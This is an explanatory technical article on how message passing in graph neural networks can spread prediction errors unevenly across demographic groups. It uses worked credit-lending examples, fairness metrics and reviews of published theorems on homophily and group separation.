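# How message passing in graph neural networks spreads prediction error unevenly across groups

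## What a graph neural network computes and how its fairness is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a prediction for each member of a network from the member's own data and the data of the members connected to it. The network may consist of people and friendships, firms and invoices, or papers and citations. Using the connections often makes predictions more accurate, but it also makes a person's prediction depend partly on the people they are connected to. Groups of people (men and women, young and old, residents of two regions) tend to have different connections. Research on the fairness of GNNs examines how far this ties predictions to group membership, and whether it makes mistakes more common in one group than in another.

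For example, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Default Prediction via Motif-preserving Graph Neural Network with Curriculum Learning*, describe a model built at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, to predict which users will fail to repay a loan. Its inputs include a user's gender, age, log-in habits and loan history, along with a network of friendships, trades and money transfers. On consumer loans, in a sample of about a million users, defaulters' direct trading contacts defaulted 8.9 times as often as those of people who repaid, and defaulters' friends defaulted 4.1 times as often as repayers' friends.

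A borrower's contacts carry information about the borrower, but they can also mislead. Wang and colleagues show one user who defaulted although most of his direct contacts were good payers. A model that uses only direct links would probably have classed him as safe. Such a model could also make the opposite mistake and class a reliable borrower as risky because his friends are in arrears. If arrears are more common in one district, the model will make this second mistake more often for reliable borrowers who live there.

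Lenders have a reason to accept the risk, because GNNs can improve credit decisions. *DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used six years of tax invoices to score Korean businesses through their trading partners, then added the scores to a rating agency's credit model. In a simulated approval exercise, the share of sole proprietors who qualified for credit rose from 36.13 to 47.24 percent, while the default rate among those approved fell from 0.14 to 0.11 percent. The gain was smaller on a large consumer-credit dataset, where *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (Yang and Vasistha, 2026) found that a GNN alone added little to a strong model without network data, and that combining the two worked best.

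### The setting

Mathematicians call such a network a graph. It consists of nodes (here the borrowers) and edges (the links between pairs of them), and a node's degree is its number of edges. Each node v has a list of numbers, called its features, and a label yᵥ, the fact to predict, which could be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not.

A graph neural network is usually trained on the whole graph, including the features of every node, but with labels for only a few nodes, called the training nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, worked this way on Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers in seven subject classes, linked by citations. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested the model on papers whose labels it had not seen.

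Earlier methods for this problem added a penalty whenever two linked nodes received different predictions. Kipf and Welling pointed out that the penalty relies on the assumption that linked nodes probably share a label, whereas an edge may mean something else. They dropped the penalty and made the graph an input to the model. A weaker form of the assumption remains, because averaging over neighbours makes the representations of linked nodes more similar.

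### One step of message passing

Message passing is the step in which each node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. A model repeats it once per layer. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced, a layer computes for each node v

h′ᵥ = σ( W · Σ cᵥᵤ hᵤ ), with the sum running over v itself and all its neighbours u.

Here hᵤ is the current representation of node u, which at the first layer is simply its features. W is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node. The function σ is a simple nonlinear one, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The coefficient cᵥᵤ fixes how much node u counts in the sum for node v, and it comes from the graph alone. Write nᵥ for the degree of v plus one, the extra one standing for the node itself. Two normalisations are common:

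- Divide by the node's own degree: cᵥᵤ = 1/nᵥ. This is a plain average.
- Divide by the square root of both degrees: cᵥᵤ = 1/√(nᵥnᵤ). This is Kipf and Welling's version, and it shrinks the contribution of neighbours who have many links.

In this example, borrower A has three contacts and a single feature, a late-payment score between 0 and 1. W is 1 to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Node | Score | n | Weight, own degree | Weight, both degrees |
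|---|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0.2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/√(4·4) = 1/4 |
| Contact B | 0.9 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/√(4·4) = 1/4 |
| Contact C | 0.6 | 9 | 1/4 | 1/√(4·9) = 1/6 |
| Contact D | 0.3 | 25 | 1/4 | 1/√(4·25) = 1/10 |
| **New value for A** | | | **0.50** | **0.405** |

A's own record is good, but both versions at least double A's score. If the lender turns down everyone above 0.45, A is denied the loan under the plain average but not under the other version. An ordinary neural network given the same features but not the graph would have used only A's own 0.2. Researchers call this the MLP (multilayer perceptron) baseline and use it to isolate what message passing adds. The gain is large on a citation network, where *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 55.9 percent accuracy for a two-layer network without the graph and 79.8 percent for a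 two-layer GCN.

The square-root weights in the last column of the table add up to about 0.77, whereas the weights in a plain average always add up to 1. If a borrower has 24 contacts, each with three links, every contact gets weight 1/√(25·4) = 1/10 and the borrower gets 1/25, so the weights add up to 2.44. With the square-root version, the size of a node's representation therefore depends on its degree even if everyone in the network has the same features, which matters when groups have different numbers of connections.

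Other GNNs also combine information from a node's neighbours, but in different ways. Yang and Vasistha average over the neighbours only and keep the node's own representation separate from that average, so that the model can weigh each one. Attention networks compute the coefficients from the features of both nodes. Adding a second layer brings in the neighbours of neighbours.

### Who connects to whom

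A sensitive attribute is a property such as gender, race, age or region that defines the groups to compare. Sensitive homophily is the tendency of nodes with the same sensitive attribute to connect to each other, and label homophily is the same tendency for nodes with the same true label. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) measures sensitive homophily as the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same sensitive attribute. The same formula works equally well for labels.

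An example with four people shows that the two can differ. Groups 1 and 2 each have one member who will repay and one who will default. Their risk scores are 0.1 and 0.7, respectively, in group 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 in group 2. A cutoff of 0.5 on these raw scores classifies all four people correctly.

Suppose each person is linked only to the other member of their own group. Sensitive homophily is then 1 and label homophily is 0. After one step of averaging, both members of group 1 have 0.4 and both members of group 2 have 0.6, so the cutoff passes everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 2. Two of the four predictions are wrong. Now suppose the same four people, with the same features, are linked differently, with the two repayers linked to each other and the two defaulters linked to each other. Sensitive homophily is 0, label homophily is 1, the averages are 0.2 for the repayers and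 0.8 for the defaulters, and all four predictions are right.

High homophily should be compared with the level expected by chance. If one group makes up 90 percent of the nodes and links form at random, about 82 percent of edges (0.9² + 0.1²) will join members of the same group. Chen and colleagues also give the assortativity coefficient, which subtracts the share expected by chance. They interpret zero as meaning that every edge joins different groups, but by their formula it means that the share of same-group edges equals the share expected by chance. A network with only cross-group edges has a negative value.

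### Dependence on group and unequal error

Write ŷ for the model's prediction, y for the true label and s for the group, with 1 as the favourable outcome. Three gaps compare two groups:

- Statistical parity gap: ΔSP = |P(ŷ=1 | s=0) − P(ŷ=1 | s=1)|. This is the difference in the share of favourable predictions. Many papers call it demographic parity.
- Equal opportunity gap: ΔEO = |P(ŷ=1 | y=1, s=0) − P(ŷ=1 | y=1, s=1)|. It makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is favourable.
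- Error gap: |P(ŷ≠y | s=0) − P(ŷ≠y | s=1)|, the difference in the share of wrong predictions.

ΔSP measures how far predictions depend on group membership, whether or not they are correct, so it does not use the true label. The error gap measures how much more often the model is wrong about one group than the other. ΔEO also uses the true label but compares only one kind of mistake, predicting "no" for someone whose true label is "yes". Chen and colleagues use the same symbol, ΔEO, for equalised odds, a stricter measure that compares both kinds of mistake.

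The next table applies all three to two lending models. Each group has ten applicants. Eight would repay in group A and two in group B.

| | Group A: approved | Group B: approved | ΔSP | ΔEO | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 repayers, 0 defaulters | 2 repayers, 6 defaulters | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 8 repayers, 1 defaulter | 2 repayers, 1 defaulter | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 approves eight people in each group, but it makes no mistakes in group A and six in group B. Model 2 makes one mistake in each group, but it approves nine people in group A and three in group B. ΔEO is zero for both models because each approves everyone who would repay.

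Some of this conflict is arithmetic, so no model design can remove it. Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the true repayment rate by at most the group's error rate. With repayment rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a model with ΔSP = 0 must therefore have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 0.6. Whether this is an argument against ΔSP depends on whether the labels are sound. If they record past discrimination, such as arrests that resulted from heavier policing, a model that predicts them accurately reproduces that discrimination, which ΔSP may reveal but the error gap will not. If the labels are sound, pushing ΔSP to zero means deliberately introducing errors. The error gap also counts wrongly refused and wrongly granted loans together, although they affect people very differently.

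GNN researchers mostly report ΔSP and ΔEO. *Grad2Fair* (2026) still describes them as the common measures, and in *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) derive bounds on the parity gap and build a model to reduce it. Among the fairness notions for node classification that Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) survey in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, the closest to an error gap is degree-related fairness, which requires similar accuracy at every degree.

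The habit has a cost, which Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FairGSE*, demonstrate. A model that predicts the favourable outcome for everybody has ΔSP = 0 and ΔEO = 0. In the lending example it would be wrong about two people in group A and eight in group B. Ye and colleagues found published fairness methods drifting towards this solution on Credit, a test network in which 78 percent of the labels are positive. A plain GCN there had an accuracy of 75.71 percent, a ΔSP of 14.63 points and a ΔEO of 12.31 points. FairSIN, a method for neutralising group information, improved on all three, with 77.88 percent, 0.52 and 0.40. It also gave a positive prediction to 99.76 percent of the people whose true label was negative. Its accuracy is just about what one gets by saying yes to everyone. (Ye and colleagues describe FairSIN as classing nearly all customers as defaulters. With 78 percent of labels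 positive, "will pay" is the likelier meaning of a positive label.)

Some work uses a narrower criterion, counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a person's prediction would change if only their sensitive attribute changed. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) trains GNNs to pass this test. A GNN can easily pass it while its prediction still depends on the attributes of the person's neighbours, which the test leaves unchanged.

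### The usual test networks

Fairness work on GNNs took shape around 2021. An early and much-copied example is FairGNN, which Dai and Wang presented in *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020). They argued that graph structure and message passing can magnify the bias already in the training data, and designed the method for cases where the sensitive attribute is known for only some of the nodes. Most later papers test on some of the same few networks:

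- Pokec-z and Pokec-n: 67,797 and 66,569 users of the Slovak social network Pokec, with friendships as edges, region as the sensitive attribute and field of work as the label.
- NBA: 403 basketball players, with an edge where one follows another on Twitter, country as the sensitive attribute and a high or low salary as the label.
- German: clients of a German bank, with gender as the sensitive attribute and good or bad credit risk as the label.
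- Credit: 30,000 credit card customers, with age as the sensitive attribute and default on an upcoming payment as the outcome to predict.
- Recidivism, also called Bail: defendants in US state courts between 1990 and 2009, with race as the sensitive attribute. Agarwal and colleagues describe the task as deciding on release on bail, *FairMILE* (2022) as predicting violent crime.

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the last three, which are ordinary tables turned into graphs by linking people with similar records. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed a new benchmark in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* because of this and other weaknesses in the test data.

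Sensitive homophily is high in the networks for which Ye and colleagues give counts. The average Pokec-n user has 16.53 connections, of which 0.73 lead to the other region, so about 96 percent of links stay within a region. The share of links within a group is about 95 percent in Pokec-z and 96 percent for the age groups in Credit. The Pokec links are friendships that people chose, while the Credit links come from the rule that the dataset's makers used to connect similar customers.

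## How an error moves from a node to its neighbours

"Error propagation" is a loose term, because a standard graph neural network (GNN) passes representations along the edges rather than predictions, and the calculation does not track whether a value is right or wrong.

Some older methods did pass predictions. In collective inference, a model classifies linked items together, so its current guess about one item becomes evidence about the next. *Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification* (Jensen, Neville and Gallagher, 2004) gives hyperlinked documents and related financial transactions as examples, and cites several studies in which the approach significantly reduced classification error. However, a wrong guess can mislead later ones, a problem that *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Relational Logistic Regression via Partial Network Crawls* (2017) calls inference error.

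A mistake can spread through a GNN in three ways. When the model makes a prediction, misleading data about a node's neighbours enter that node's average. During training, a mistake on one training node changes the weight matrix W, which all nodes share. And some methods pass labels or the model's known mistakes from node to node to correct its predictions.

### Misleading inputs and influence weights

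The simplest case is a GNN with one feature, plain averaging and no nonlinear function σ. Suppose node u's recorded value is xᵤ = tᵤ + eᵤ, where tᵤ is the correct value and eᵤ is the input error. Let P be the row-normalised connection matrix, whose entry in row v and column u is 1/nᵥ if u is v or one of v's neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the learned weights, which multiply every node's value by the same factor, one layer turns the list of values x into Px, and L layers turn it into Pᴸx.

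The output for node v is therefore a weighted sum Σ wᵥᵤxᵤ, where wᵥᵤ is the entry of Pᴸ in row v and column u. These entries are the influence weights. Each row of P adds up to 1, so the influence weights for v also add up to 1. Subtracting v's own correct value gives

output − tᵥ = Σ wᵥᵤeᵤ + Σ wᵥᵤ(tᵤ − tᵥ).

The first sum contains the input errors of v and the nodes around it, each multiplied by its influence weight. The second sum can be large even if every record is correct, because v's neighbours may differ from v. In the earlier example, the raw scores classified all four people correctly, and the two wrong predictions came entirely from the second sum.

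The influence weight wᵥᵤ is also the probability that a random walk starting at v is at u after L steps. At each step, the walk either stays where it is or moves to a neighbour, with the same chance for every option.

Borrower A from the earlier example has three contacts, B, C and D, who have 3, 8 and 24 contacts respectively. Assume that B, C and D are not linked to each other and have no contacts in common except A. With two layers, A's own record has a weight of 0.16 in A's score. Each of B's other contacts has a weight of 1/4 · 1/4 = 0.0625, and each of D's other contacts has a weight of 1/4 · 1/25 = 0.01. A false late payment in the file of one of B's other contacts, whom A may never have met, therefore changes A's score about six times as much as the same mistake in the file of one of D's.

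Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, extended this result to GCNs with the ReLU function. They measured the influence of u on v by how strongly v's final representation responds to a small change in u's features, as a share of the total over all nodes. For a GCN with plain averaging, they proved that these shares equal the random-walk probabilities in expectation. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that ReLU lets every path through the calculation pass with the same probability. In the trained GCNs they examined, the pattern of influence still looked close to the random walk's.

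With the same number of layers, a graph neural network can draw on very different numbers of people depending on where a person sits in the graph. In a social network from Google Plus, Xu and colleagues show that a walk from the densely connected core covers almost the whole graph within a few steps, while a walk from a thinly connected branch covers only a small fraction until it reaches the core. If most members of a group are on such branches, the model's predictions for them depend on few people's records.

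### Independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

Suppose the input errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The weighted sum Σ wᵥᵤeᵤ then has variance σ² Σ wᵥᵤ². Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, call Σ wᵥᵤ² the collision probability, because it is the chance that two independent random walks from v end at the same node. They use it to bound the probability that a GNN misclassifies a node.

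A person with nine contacts has ten equal weights, including one for their own record, so the collision probability is 10 · 0.1² = 0.1. A person with one contact has two equal weights, and the collision probability is 0.5. The standard deviation of the error falls to 0.32 of its original size for the person with nine contacts, but only to 0.71 for the person with one. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. For borrower A, two layers draw on the records of 36 people, but the collision probability is 0.071, the same as for 14 people with equal weights.

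Averaging does not remove an error that neighbours share. If every error around v contains the same amount b, the weighted sum also contains b, because the weights add up to 1. Suppose a phone company that serves one district reports bills as late when customers paid them on time. Everyone in the district then looks a little riskier than they are, and averaging over more of them does not correct this.

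Most real errors lie between these extremes. If any two errors around v have correlation ρ, and c is the collision probability, the variance is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)c).

If the neighbours' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, averaging ten of them with equal weights reduces the variance to 0.37 of its original value, compared with 0.1 for independent errors. Adding more neighbours cannot reduce it below 0.3.

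### A worked example with two groups

Suppose group B has an average shared error of 0.4 and group A has none. Individual errors vary independently around these averages with a spread of 1. Each node averages over ten nodes, including itself. Group separation, the distance between the group averages divided by the spread, starts at 0.4.

If nine of the ten nodes come from the node's own group, members of B keep 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36 of the shared error, and members of A receive 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04. The distance between the groups shrinks to 0.32, but the spread shrinks much more, also to about 0.32, so group separation rises to about 1.0. If only six of the ten come from the node's own group, B keeps 0.24, A receives 0.16, and group separation falls to 0.25.

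The effect on mistakes depends on the cutoff. Suppose that all these people would repay, that their correct score is 0, and that errors follow a bell curve. If a lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.5, every refusal is a mistake.

| | No averaging | Nine of ten from own group | Six of ten from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, group A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average error, group B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
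| Spread | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Group separation | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Wrongly refused, group A | 30.9% | 7.3% | 14.1% |
| Wrongly refused, group B | 46.0% | 32.9% | 20.5% |
| Error gap | 15.2 points | 25.6 points | 6.4 points |

Averaging reduces error for both groups in both networks. In the segregated network, it reduces A's error so much more than B's that the gap between them grows by ten points. B's error would be much lower in the mixed network than in the segregated one, and A's would be somewhat higher.

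The effect of averaging depends on the cutoff, even in the segregated network. With a cutoff of 0.8, the error gap shrinks from 13 points to 7, although group separation more than doubles. With a cutoff of 0.3, averaging raises the share of B's members whom the lender wrongly refuses from 54.0 to 57.5 percent. Without averaging, chance errors move some members of B back below the cutoff. Averaging removes most of these errors and leaves the typical member at 0.36, above the cutoff. Greater group separation can therefore signal a wider error gap, but it does not determine the gap's size or even whether the gap grows or shrinks.

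### When separation grows

The general condition takes two lines. Let h be the share of the averaged nodes that come from the node's own group, n the number of nodes averaged, and δ the distance between the group averages. After one step B has hδ and A has (1 − h)δ, so the distance is |2h − 1|δ. The spread falls from σ to σ/√n. One step of averaging therefore multiplies group separation by |2h − 1|√n, and separation grows only if

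|2h − 1|√n > 1.

When nodes mostly average their own group, averaging drives groups apart only if the own-group share is above 75 percent for n = 4, 66 percent for n = 10, and 55 percent for n = 100. Better-connected networks need less segregation for this to happen. In Pokec-n, where nearly all of the average user's links stay within one region, the factor is about 3.8.

The absolute value matters when people mostly link outside their group. If the node itself is the only one of the ten nodes from its own group, B's members keep an error of 0.04 and A's members receive 0.36. The gap in error between the groups is as large as in the segregated network, but A now has most of the error that started in B.

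The derivation rests on three assumptions: the model is linear, every node has the same own-group share and number of neighbours, and individual errors are independent with the same spread in both groups. Independence is the least realistic, because friends in one region also share other things, such as a workplace or a family. With a correlation of 0.3 among the ten individual errors, the factor in the segregated example drops from 2.5 to 1.3, and the factor of 3.8 for Pokec-n is probably too high for the same reason. Differences in neighbourhood composition matter most to individuals. A member of A with five contacts from B receives 0.2 of the shared error, five times the group's average. As for linearity, a trained model with several features can rely on those in which the groups differ less, but ordinary training encourages this only if it helps to fit the labels.

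Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) found the same threshold for classes instead of groups. In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, they studied a random network in which two nodes are linked with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. They proved that averaging over neighbours lowers a node's chance of misclassification under the best linear classifier if its degree exceeds (p+q)²/(p−q)². This is the condition above, since h is p/(p+q) in this network. For p = 9q the threshold is 1.56 (Ma and colleagues give 1.23), so two neighbours are enough.

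The model is meant to separate classes, but separating sensitive groups makes its predictions depend on group membership. Where classes and sensitive groups overlap, as when most people in one district are in arrears, the same edges separate both.

Ma and colleagues also tested the prediction that links between different classes can help. They started from Cora, where 81 percent of edges join papers of the same class, and added edges between classes according to a fixed pattern for each class. Accuracy first fell and then rose. When only a quarter of the edges joined papers of the same class, accuracy was 86 percent, higher than on the original network. When they added edges between classes at random instead, accuracy kept falling.

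Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, analysed the same kind of random network and found the same trade-off. Averaging moves the class averages closer by the factor (p−q)/(p+q) and divides the variance by roughly the degree. In a dense enough network, a linear classifier can then separate classes whose averages are closer together, by a factor of about the square root of the degree, than it could without averaging. They add that averaging can do harm when the features are reliable and the links are not. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) proves that, for a fixed classifier, adding same-class links and removing cross-class links lowers the chance of misclassification when same-class links already outnumber cross-class ones.

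In Kariotakis and Konar's work on fairness, the bound on the parity gap depends on the same two quantities, the distance between the groups' average representations and how the representations vary within each group.

### More layers, self-loops, normalisation and attention

**More layers.** *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates two effects of depth. Mixing brings the averages of different classes together, and denoising reduces the spread within each class. Each layer multiplies the distance between the averages by (p−q)/(p+q), which is 2h − 1 in the notation above. The spread falls quickly at first, but in a network of N nodes the variance can never go below σ²/N, the variance of an equally weighted average over all nodes.

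The same arithmetic applies to sensitive groups. In the segregated example, a second layer reduces the distance between the groups from 0.32 to 0.256 and the spread from 0.32 to 0.14 if the network has no short loops, so group separation rises again, from 1.0 to about 1.8. In a network of 1,000 people, the spread cannot fall below 0.032, but each layer still reduces the distance between the groups by a fifth, so separation is below its starting value of 0.4 by the sixteenth layer at the latest.

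Wu and colleagues show that the number of layers at which mixing outweighs denoising grows very slowly with the size of the network, staying below ten even for a million nodes. This is one reason practical GNNs are shallow. At the usual depth of two or three layers, denoising may still be the stronger effect, and separation between groups grows.

Some models mix a fixed part of the original input back in after every averaging step, a scheme called personalised PageRank. This slows both mixing and denoising. Wu and colleagues found that it makes deep models more robust, but does worse than ordinary averaging on large networks or those with strong communities, because the loss of denoising outweighs the reduction in mixing.

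**Self-loops and residual connections.** A self-loop includes a node in its own average, as in all the examples here. It matters most for people with few links. Without it, someone with one contact takes on that contact's value entirely, and the collision probability is 1; with it, the probability is 0.5. For someone with nine contacts, the self-loop only lowers the probability from 0.11 to 0.10. So for a single layer, the self-loop reduces the ratio between the two people's probabilities from nine to five. But Subramonian and colleagues, whose measure also covers deeper models, conclude that self-loops widen the differences between nodes of different degree and that residual connections narrow them.

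A residual connection adds the node's previous representation to the new average. Xu and colleagues found that it acts like a random walk that tends to stay at its current node. If half of the output in the segregated example came from the node's own value and half from the ten-node average, group separation would rise from 0.4 to 0.63 instead of 1.0. The output would also be noisier than the average alone, because the spread would fall only to 0.57.

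With Kipf and Welling's symmetric normalisation, which uses square-root weights, the influence weight after L layers is √(nᵥ/nᵤ) times the random-walk probability. The influence weights need not add up to 1, so a shared error of 0.4 becomes 0.31 for borrower A and 0.98 for the earlier borrower whose 24 contacts have three links each.

The useful signal grows by the same factor, so a larger error alone does not make the well-connected borrower's prediction less reliable. The difference in scale matters when one cutoff applies to everybody. Subramonian and colleagues found that, under this normalisation, nodes with few links tend to lie closer to the boundary between classes, although their representations often vary less. Under plain averaging, nodes with few and many links have similar average representations, but the representations vary more among nodes with few links.

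In an attention network, the learned weights for each node add up to 1, so an error that all its neighbours share passes through in full. Independent errors cancel less if the model concentrates its weight on a few neighbours. With half the weight on one of ten nodes and the rest spread evenly, the spread of the error falls only to 0.53 of its original value. A model can use attention to give unreliable neighbours less weight. But if it favours neighbours with similar features, it may favour those with the same shared error, which raises the effective own-group share without changing any links.

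### Errors on training nodes

A wrong label can affect neighbours although a standard GNN never passes labels along edges. Let x̄ᵥ be the list of averaged features of node v, ŷᵥ the predicted probability of the favourable outcome and yᵥ the recorded label. In a linear model with the usual loss function, one training step with step size η changes the score of any node i by

−η Σ (ŷᵥ − yᵥ)(x̄ᵥ · x̄ᵢ), with the sum running over the training nodes v.

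The first bracket is the model's error on training node v, measured against its recorded label. The second is the dot product of the averaged features of v and i, so it is large when the two nodes have similar averages. Neighbours average many of the same nodes, so their averages tend to be similar, and a wrong label at v pulls their scores in the wrong direction. It does the same to people elsewhere in the network who resemble v but have no link to it. Groups with few training nodes contribute little to the sum, so the shared weights may suit mainly the majority.

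Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *NoisyGL*, measured how wrong training labels affect neighbouring nodes in Cora by switching 30 percent of the training labels to random other classes. A GCN then correctly classified 80.8 percent of unlabelled papers next to a correctly labelled training paper, 72.0 percent of those with no labelled neighbour and 51.6 percent of those next to a wrongly labelled one. The differences were smaller on a network of photo products with 31 links per node, where the three figures were 92.2, 89.8 and 87.0 percent, because most nodes there have many labelled neighbours to outweigh a wrong one.

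The difference between independent and shared errors also appears in training labels, where having many links protects much better against random mistakes than against consistent ones. On Cora, random mistakes in half of the training labels reduced the GCN's accuracy from 80.7 to 54.4 percent. When Wang, Sun and colleagues instead switched half of the labels in each class to one fixed partner class, accuracy fell to 44.2 percent. In BlogCatalog, a social network with 66 links per node, the model reproduced the wrong label for 33 percent of the mislabelled training nodes when the mistakes were random and for 72 percent when they were consistent.

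These tests did not involve sensitive groups, but they suggest that labels that err in one direction for one group, such as arrest records from a heavily policed district, would do more damage than the same number of scattered clerical mistakes. A later benchmark, *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), also found structured mislabelling especially hard to handle. Models that gave more weight to a node's own features than to a simple average of its neighbours were more stable.

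### Passing labels and known mistakes on purpose

Label propagation makes predictions from the network and the training labels alone, without any features. It starts with the known labels and zeros everywhere else, and then repeatedly computes

G ← (1 − α)G⁰ + αSG,

where G⁰ is the starting table, S the connection matrix with symmetric normalisation and α a number between 0 and 1. Labels spread outwards from the training nodes, and each unlabelled node gets the class with the highest value. A wrong training label spreads in the same way as a right one. This simple method can compete with GNNs. On Cora, with 60 percent of the papers as training nodes, it reached 86.5 percent accuracy against 85.8 percent for a GCN, according to Huang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks*.

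Their own method, Correct and Smooth, also passes the model's mistakes along the edges. It relies on the observation that, if a model is wrong about one node, it is more likely to be wrong in a similar way about the node's neighbours. It has three steps:

1. A simple model, such as an MLP, predicts every node's label without using the links.
2. For each training node, the method calculates the residual, which is the true label minus the prediction. It spreads the residuals through the network, with zeros as the starting value for all other nodes, and adds the result to the predictions. (Huang and colleagues write the residual as prediction minus label, but adding that would make the predictions worse.)
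3. It resets the training nodes to their true labels and smooths all predictions with label propagation.

Spreading the residuals with the formula above tends to make them too small, so the method scales them up. One variant keeps the training nodes' residuals fixed, repeatedly replaces each remaining node's residual with the average of its neighbours' residuals, and multiplies the results by a factor tuned on separate labelled nodes.

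Passing on residuals can remove a shared error that ordinary message passing leaves in place. In the segregated network described earlier, eight of a person's nine contacts belong to that person's group. If all nine are training nodes with correct labels, a member of B receives an estimated error of 8/9 · 0.4 = 0.36. Subtracting it leaves an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.36 after averaging the inputs. Members of A receive an unwanted correction of 0.04. The method also picks up the contacts' individual errors, which raises the spread from 1 to 1.05 before the smoothing step reduces it.

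On a network of 2.4 million products, an MLP without the graph was right 63.4 percent of the time. Correct and Smooth raised this to 84.2 percent, above the 82.6 percent of the best GNN then known. On a map of US counties labelled by the winner of the 2016 election, the method reached 89.9 percent, compared with 87.7 for the MLP alone and 84.1 for a GCN. Huang and colleagues point to parts of Texas and Hawaii, where both a linear model and the GCN made wrong predictions because the demographic data are unusual for the country. The known results of neighbouring counties corrected the predictions there. The gain was usually smaller when they added the method to a strong GNN. Accuracy then rose from 73.6 to 73.9 percent on one citation network and from 88.1 to 89.6 percent on the counties.

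Huang and colleagues did not compare groups of people. The benefit depends on where the correct labels are, and a group with few training nodes nearby receives few corrections, or corrections from another group. If the labels are biased, the residuals are too. For example, if officials in one district recorded repaid loans as defaults, a model that correctly predicts repayment there appears to be wrong, and the method spreads the supposed correction to the neighbours.

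## Proofs that averaging over neighbours can set groups apart

In the previous section's worked example, averaging pushed two groups apart when nine of every ten averaged records came from a person's own group, and drew them together when six did. Researchers have proved several results of this kind since 2022. The proofs make different assumptions about the network and measure bias differently, and whether they find that averaging sets groups apart depends in good part on the measure.

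### A threshold for sensitive homophily

The theorem closest to the earlier condition, |2h − 1|√n > 1, comes from Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, short for Fair Message Passing. They consider a random network of N nodes in two groups, with a share g of the nodes in group 1. Two nodes of the same group have a link with probability p, and two nodes of different groups with probability q. If d is the density (the share of all possible links that exist) and ε the sensitive homophily, then

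p = dε / (g² + (1 − g)²) and q = d(1 − ε) / (2g(1 − g)).

Each node's features come from a bell-shaped distribution. Its centre, μ₁ or μ₂, depends on the node's group, and its spread is the same in both groups.

Jiang and colleagues measure bias by the mutual information between group and features, which is how much a node's features reveal about its group. This quantity has no simple formula here, so they work with an upper bound on it:

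−g ln[g + (1 − g)e^(−D₁₂)] − (1 − g) ln[(1 − g) + g e^(−D₂₁)].

D₁₂ and D₂₁ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When both groups have the same spread, each divergence equals half the squared group separation. For two groups of equal size, the bound ranges from 0, when the groups look alike, to 0.69, when the features fully determine the group. In the segregated network of the earlier example, one step of averaging raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.22.

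To state the theorem, let n₁ be the expected number of nodes over which a member of group 1 averages, including itself, and a the share of them in group 1. For a member of group 2, let n₂ be the expected number of nodes and b the share in group 1. One step of averaging multiplies the distance between the group centres by a − b and divides the variance by n₁ or n₂. The bias measure therefore rises if

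(a − b)² · min(n₁, n₂) > 1.

The definitions printed beside the theorem mix up the sizes of the two groups, so this version follows the derivation in the appendix. When the groups are the same size, a = h and b = 1 − h, and the condition is the earlier one squared.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that bias grows with sensitive homophily, with density, with the size of the network and with the balance between the groups. Density and size turn out to matter only through their product, the average number of contacts k. For equal groups in a large network the condition becomes (1 + k(2ε − 1))² > k + 1, which gives these thresholds:

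| Average number of contacts | Bias measure rises if ε is above | It also rises if ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | (never) |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Balance matters because random links already produce high homophily when one group is much larger than the other. Take 10,000 people with ten contacts each on average and a sensitive homophily of 0.9. If the groups are equal, the left-hand side of the theorem's condition is 7.4, far above 1. If one group has only 10 percent of the people, it is 0.43. In that case, 0.9 is only slightly above the 0.82 that random links would give, and about 70 percent of the records averaged for a minority member come from the majority.

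The last column of the table conflicts with the paper's summary, in which bias increases only when homophily is high enough. The condition for increased bias contains a squared term, so it also holds when people link mainly outside their group.

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues gave each node two features, with group centres at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a variance of 1, and recorded how much message passing changed the parity gap. The change was generally larger at higher homophily. It was also larger in denser or larger networks and with more balanced groups, as the theorem predicts. They then repeated the simulations to test whether the result holds when the covariances differ, which the theorem does not cover. But as they describe the set-up, both groups again share one covariance matrix (with variances of 1 and 2 for the two features), so the theorem covers this case too.

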